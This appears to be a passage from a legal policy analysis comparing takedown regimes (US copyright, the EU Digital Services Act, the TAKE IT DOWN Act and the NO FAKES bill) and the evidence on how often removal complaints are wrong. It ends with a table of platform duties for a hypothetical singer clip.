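The best evidence on how often complaints are wrong comes from copyright. In *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (2016), Jennifer Urban, Joe Karaganis and Brianna Schofield examined a sample from more than 108 million removal requests, most of them to Google's web search. About one in 25 targeted material that plainly did not match the work named in the request, and more than a quarter had other features that raised questions about their validity. These figures are a poor guide to how often people would be wrong when complaining about media that shows their own face, because automated systems sent most of the requests and the researchers judged them from the documents alone.

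YouTube's figures for the first half of 2021 can be used to argue either that Content ID claims are mostly accurate or that many are wrong. Copyright owners made more than 700 million claims through Content ID, and uploaders disputed fewer than 1% of them. But uploaders won about 60% of those disputes, or about 2.2 million. We can't tell how many other wrong claims went undisputed because uploaders didn't notice them or were afraid to dispute them.

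Nobody seems to have published comparable figures for the TAKE IT DOWN Act. Techdirt's *Hey Platforms* urges companies to report how many requests they receive and how many they reject as invalid.

The laws protect uploaders to very different degrees:

- **US copyright.** The uploader can send a counter-notice, and the platform then restores the file after 10 to 14 business days unless the owner sues. Senders who knowingly lie are liable, but courts have made this hard to prove. In *Lenz v. Universal Music* (2015), about a home video of a toddler dancing to a Prince song, the Ninth Circuit required senders to consider fair use but accepted a sincere belief, even an unreasonable one.
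- **The Digital Services Act.** The platform must give the uploader reasons. Larger platforms must also handle appeals, take part in out-of-court dispute settlement, and suspend people who frequently send manifestly unfounded notices.
- **The TAKE IT DOWN Act.** There is no counter-notice. The act protects platforms that remove images in good faith where the facts make unlawful publication apparent, even if the image turns out to be lawful.
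- **The NO FAKES bill.** The uploader can send a counter-notice, but only with a signature made in person before a notary. The platform may then restore the clip after at least 14 days if nobody sues, but it doesn't have to. A knowingly false notice or counter-notice costs at least $25,000.

EFF's *What Proponents of Digital Replica Laws Can Learn* (2025) argues that people have regularly abused copyright notices against lawful speech, and that platforms would find it even harder to spot a false notice about a likeness. It was criticizing an earlier version of the NO FAKES bill, which required the speaker to go to court within 14 days. The 2026 version partly fixes this, and it treats a failure to consider the issues in good faith as a knowing misrepresentation, which might make its penalty easier to enforce than the copyright one. But it requires a notary, and few people would visit one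 to defend a joke. *NO FAKES Act of 2026 (US S.4591)*, from the Free Speech Coalition, the adult industry's trade association, notes that the copyright system accepts an electronic signature.

This problem is worse under the TAKE IT DOWN Act. *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act* (2025), on Eric Goldman's blog, warns that the removal provisions may cover more content than the criminal provision. The removal provisions lack the criminal provision's exception for matters of public concern, so a politician could demand the removal of a newsworthy image.

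Victims' advocates reply that most of the harm comes from delay. An uploader can repost a parody that was taken down, but nobody can recall an intimate image that thousands of people have downloaded. The video in *Doe v. Twitter* had already spread widely when Twitter removed it. Some advocates share the critics' concerns. *The TAKE IT DOWN Act Becomes Law*, published by an organization for domestic violence survivors, welcomes the law's "powerful new tools" but warns of possible problems for survivors' privacy and for protected expression.

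The reply is very strong for intimate images, where a 48-hour deadline with no counter-notice may be worth its drawbacks, and strong for investment fraud. It is much weaker for satire about public figures, who can usually answer in public, and a wrongful removal during an election may not be reversed in time. The best rule would probably be quick removal followed by an easy appeal, where the origin signal would be one piece of evidence.

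### The singer clip before and after the complaint

The table assumes that the clip reached the platform as an ordinary upload with a minimum credential, and that no employee had watched it.

| Law | Before the complaint | After a valid complaint |
|---|---|---|
| US copyright safe harbor (only if the soundtrack copies a recording) | Remove the clip only if the platform has actual or red-flag knowledge of the copying; the credential is not enough | Remove the clip promptly; no duty to find copies that the notice does not locate |
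| US state likeness law | Usually nothing, because of Section 230 or because the platform does not know the use is unauthorized | Still nothing where Section 230 applies; elsewhere, the complaint can prove knowledge |
| EU Digital Services Act | Remove the clip only if the platform knows it is illegal or, for damages, if the illegality is apparent; the credential is probably not enough | Remove the clip promptly if a diligent host can see the illegality without detailed legal examination |
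| German law, on the Frankfurt appeal court's 2025 approach | No duty to search | Also find and delete copies with the same meaning |
| TAKE IT DOWN Act | Nothing, because the clip is not intimate | Nothing; for an intimate image, removal within 48 hours and reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies |
| NO FAKES bill (not yet law) | Nothing, even if the platform knows | Remove the clip as soon as feasible, along with later uploads that match its fingerprint |
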